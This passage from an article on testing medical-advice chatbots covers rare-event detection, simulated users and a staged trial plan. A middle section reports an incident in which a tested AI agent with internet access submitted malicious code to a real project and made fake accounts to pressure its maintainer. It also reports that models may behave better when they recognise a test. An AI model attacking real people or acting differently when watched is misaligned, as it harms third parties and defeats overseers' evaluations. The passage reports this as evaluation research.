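| Ethics | No user at risk | Low risk with invented cases | Bad advice can cause real harm | Privacy |
| Rare events | Can create them, but not say how common they are | Usually too small to find them | Finds them only if very large | Best chance of finding them |
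| Causal evidence | Strong, but only about models talking to models | Strong | Strong only with random assignment | Weak |

Rare events show why no single method is enough. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000. The Oxford trial collected 1,800 answers from people using chatbots, and a trial of that size would have only about a 16 per cent chance of including one such conversation. Ten million logged conversations would contain about 1,000, but someone would have to find them. The log of a conversation about chest pain would also not normally record whether the person called an ambulance.

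A field test can fill that gap if the researchers contact people afterwards. If they also offer the product to a random half of those who agree to take part, they can measure its effect on real decisions. They still have to measure the right thing, which OpenAI failed to do when it tried its sycophantic update on real users.

### When a model recognises a test

All testing before release assumes that the model will behave the same way in real use. That assumption is weaker now that models recognise tests more often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, faced a version of this problem in 2026.

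AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of hacking ability in which models had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. On 28 July 2026, security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems and found that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

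An obvious explanation is that the model thought nothing in the test was real. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, AISI checked this by replaying the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Either a belief that the target was fake was not the main cause, or the model didn't believe what it was told, and the replays can't easily distinguish the two. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so asking a model whether an action is harmful is a poor way to predict whether it will take that action.

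Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also described the situation as a test more often. Better training may have made them safer, or they may have behaved well because they recognized the test, so the lower attack rate is weak evidence of what they would do outside one. AISI acknowledges a related limit in its separate tests for sabotage by AI models, because a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

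Simulated users could make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested. If their messages are unusually polite, complete and alike, the model may learn to associate that style with testing. Developers can check for this by starting some test conversations with real users' messages and others with simulated ones, then comparing the model's behaviour. A difference would be a warning, but it could also mean that the simulated requests were easier.

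Field tests and logs avoid most of the problem because the conversations are real. But the July incident is also a reason to be careful about making agent tests more realistic. An agent with real internet access can harm people who never agreed to take part, so testers need to restrict what it can reach and watch what it does.

### A plan for one product

Suppose a regional health service wants to put a chatbot on its website to help people decide where to seek care. The site already has pages about common symptoms. Before any testing, the service decides that the main result will be whether people choose the right level of care. It will also count separately the emergencies in which people choose less urgent care. The numbers below are illustrative.

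1. **Scripted cases and red teaming.** Doctors write 40 cases, including ten emergencies, and agree on the right level of care for each. The developers give the chatbot each complete case several times, and reject any version that often gets it wrong even with all the facts. Red teamers separately try to extract private data and provoke dangerous advice.

2. **Simulated users.** Five personas discuss each case five times, which makes 1,000 conversations for each version of the chatbot. At least two different models play the personas, and in half the conversations they withhold the decisive symptom until the chatbot asks for it. The developers also run a deliberately bad version of the chatbot that never asks questions. If it scores as well as the others, the simulation isn't testing what went wrong in Oxford, and they need to fix it before relying on it.

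3. **A randomised trial.** Volunteers work through the same cases with either the chatbot or the existing web pages. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two success rates that average *p*, each group needs about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people. If 44 per cent choose correctly with the web pages and the service hopes for 54 per cent with the chatbot, that is about 400 people per group. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,600. The service recruits people of different ages and dialects, but 400 per group is too few to measure the chatbot's benefit separately for each of them.

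4. **A check on the simulator.** The developers compare simulated and real results case by case. If people struggle with the same cases as the simulated users, the developers can put more trust in the simulation when they test small updates. If not, they use it only to look for faults.

5. **A field test.** The service offers the chatbot to a random half of the website visitors who consent. Everyone keeps access to the web pages and the emergency number. Nurses review conversations that mention danger signs on the same day, and the service decides beforehand what would make it stop the test. The next day it asks people in both groups where they sought care.

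6. **Logs after launch.** Clinicians read a random sample of conversations each month, along with any that users or software have flagged. A random sample of 300 with no dangerous advice only shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 per cent, so the flagged conversations are essential for finding rarer failures. When clinicians find a new kind of failure, the developers write it into a simulated user's part and test every later version against it.

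The decision to go ahead should depend more on the trial in step 3 than on the simulation. If people choose no better with the chatbot than with the existing pages, the service shouldn't move on to the field test, however well the chatbot did with simulated patients.
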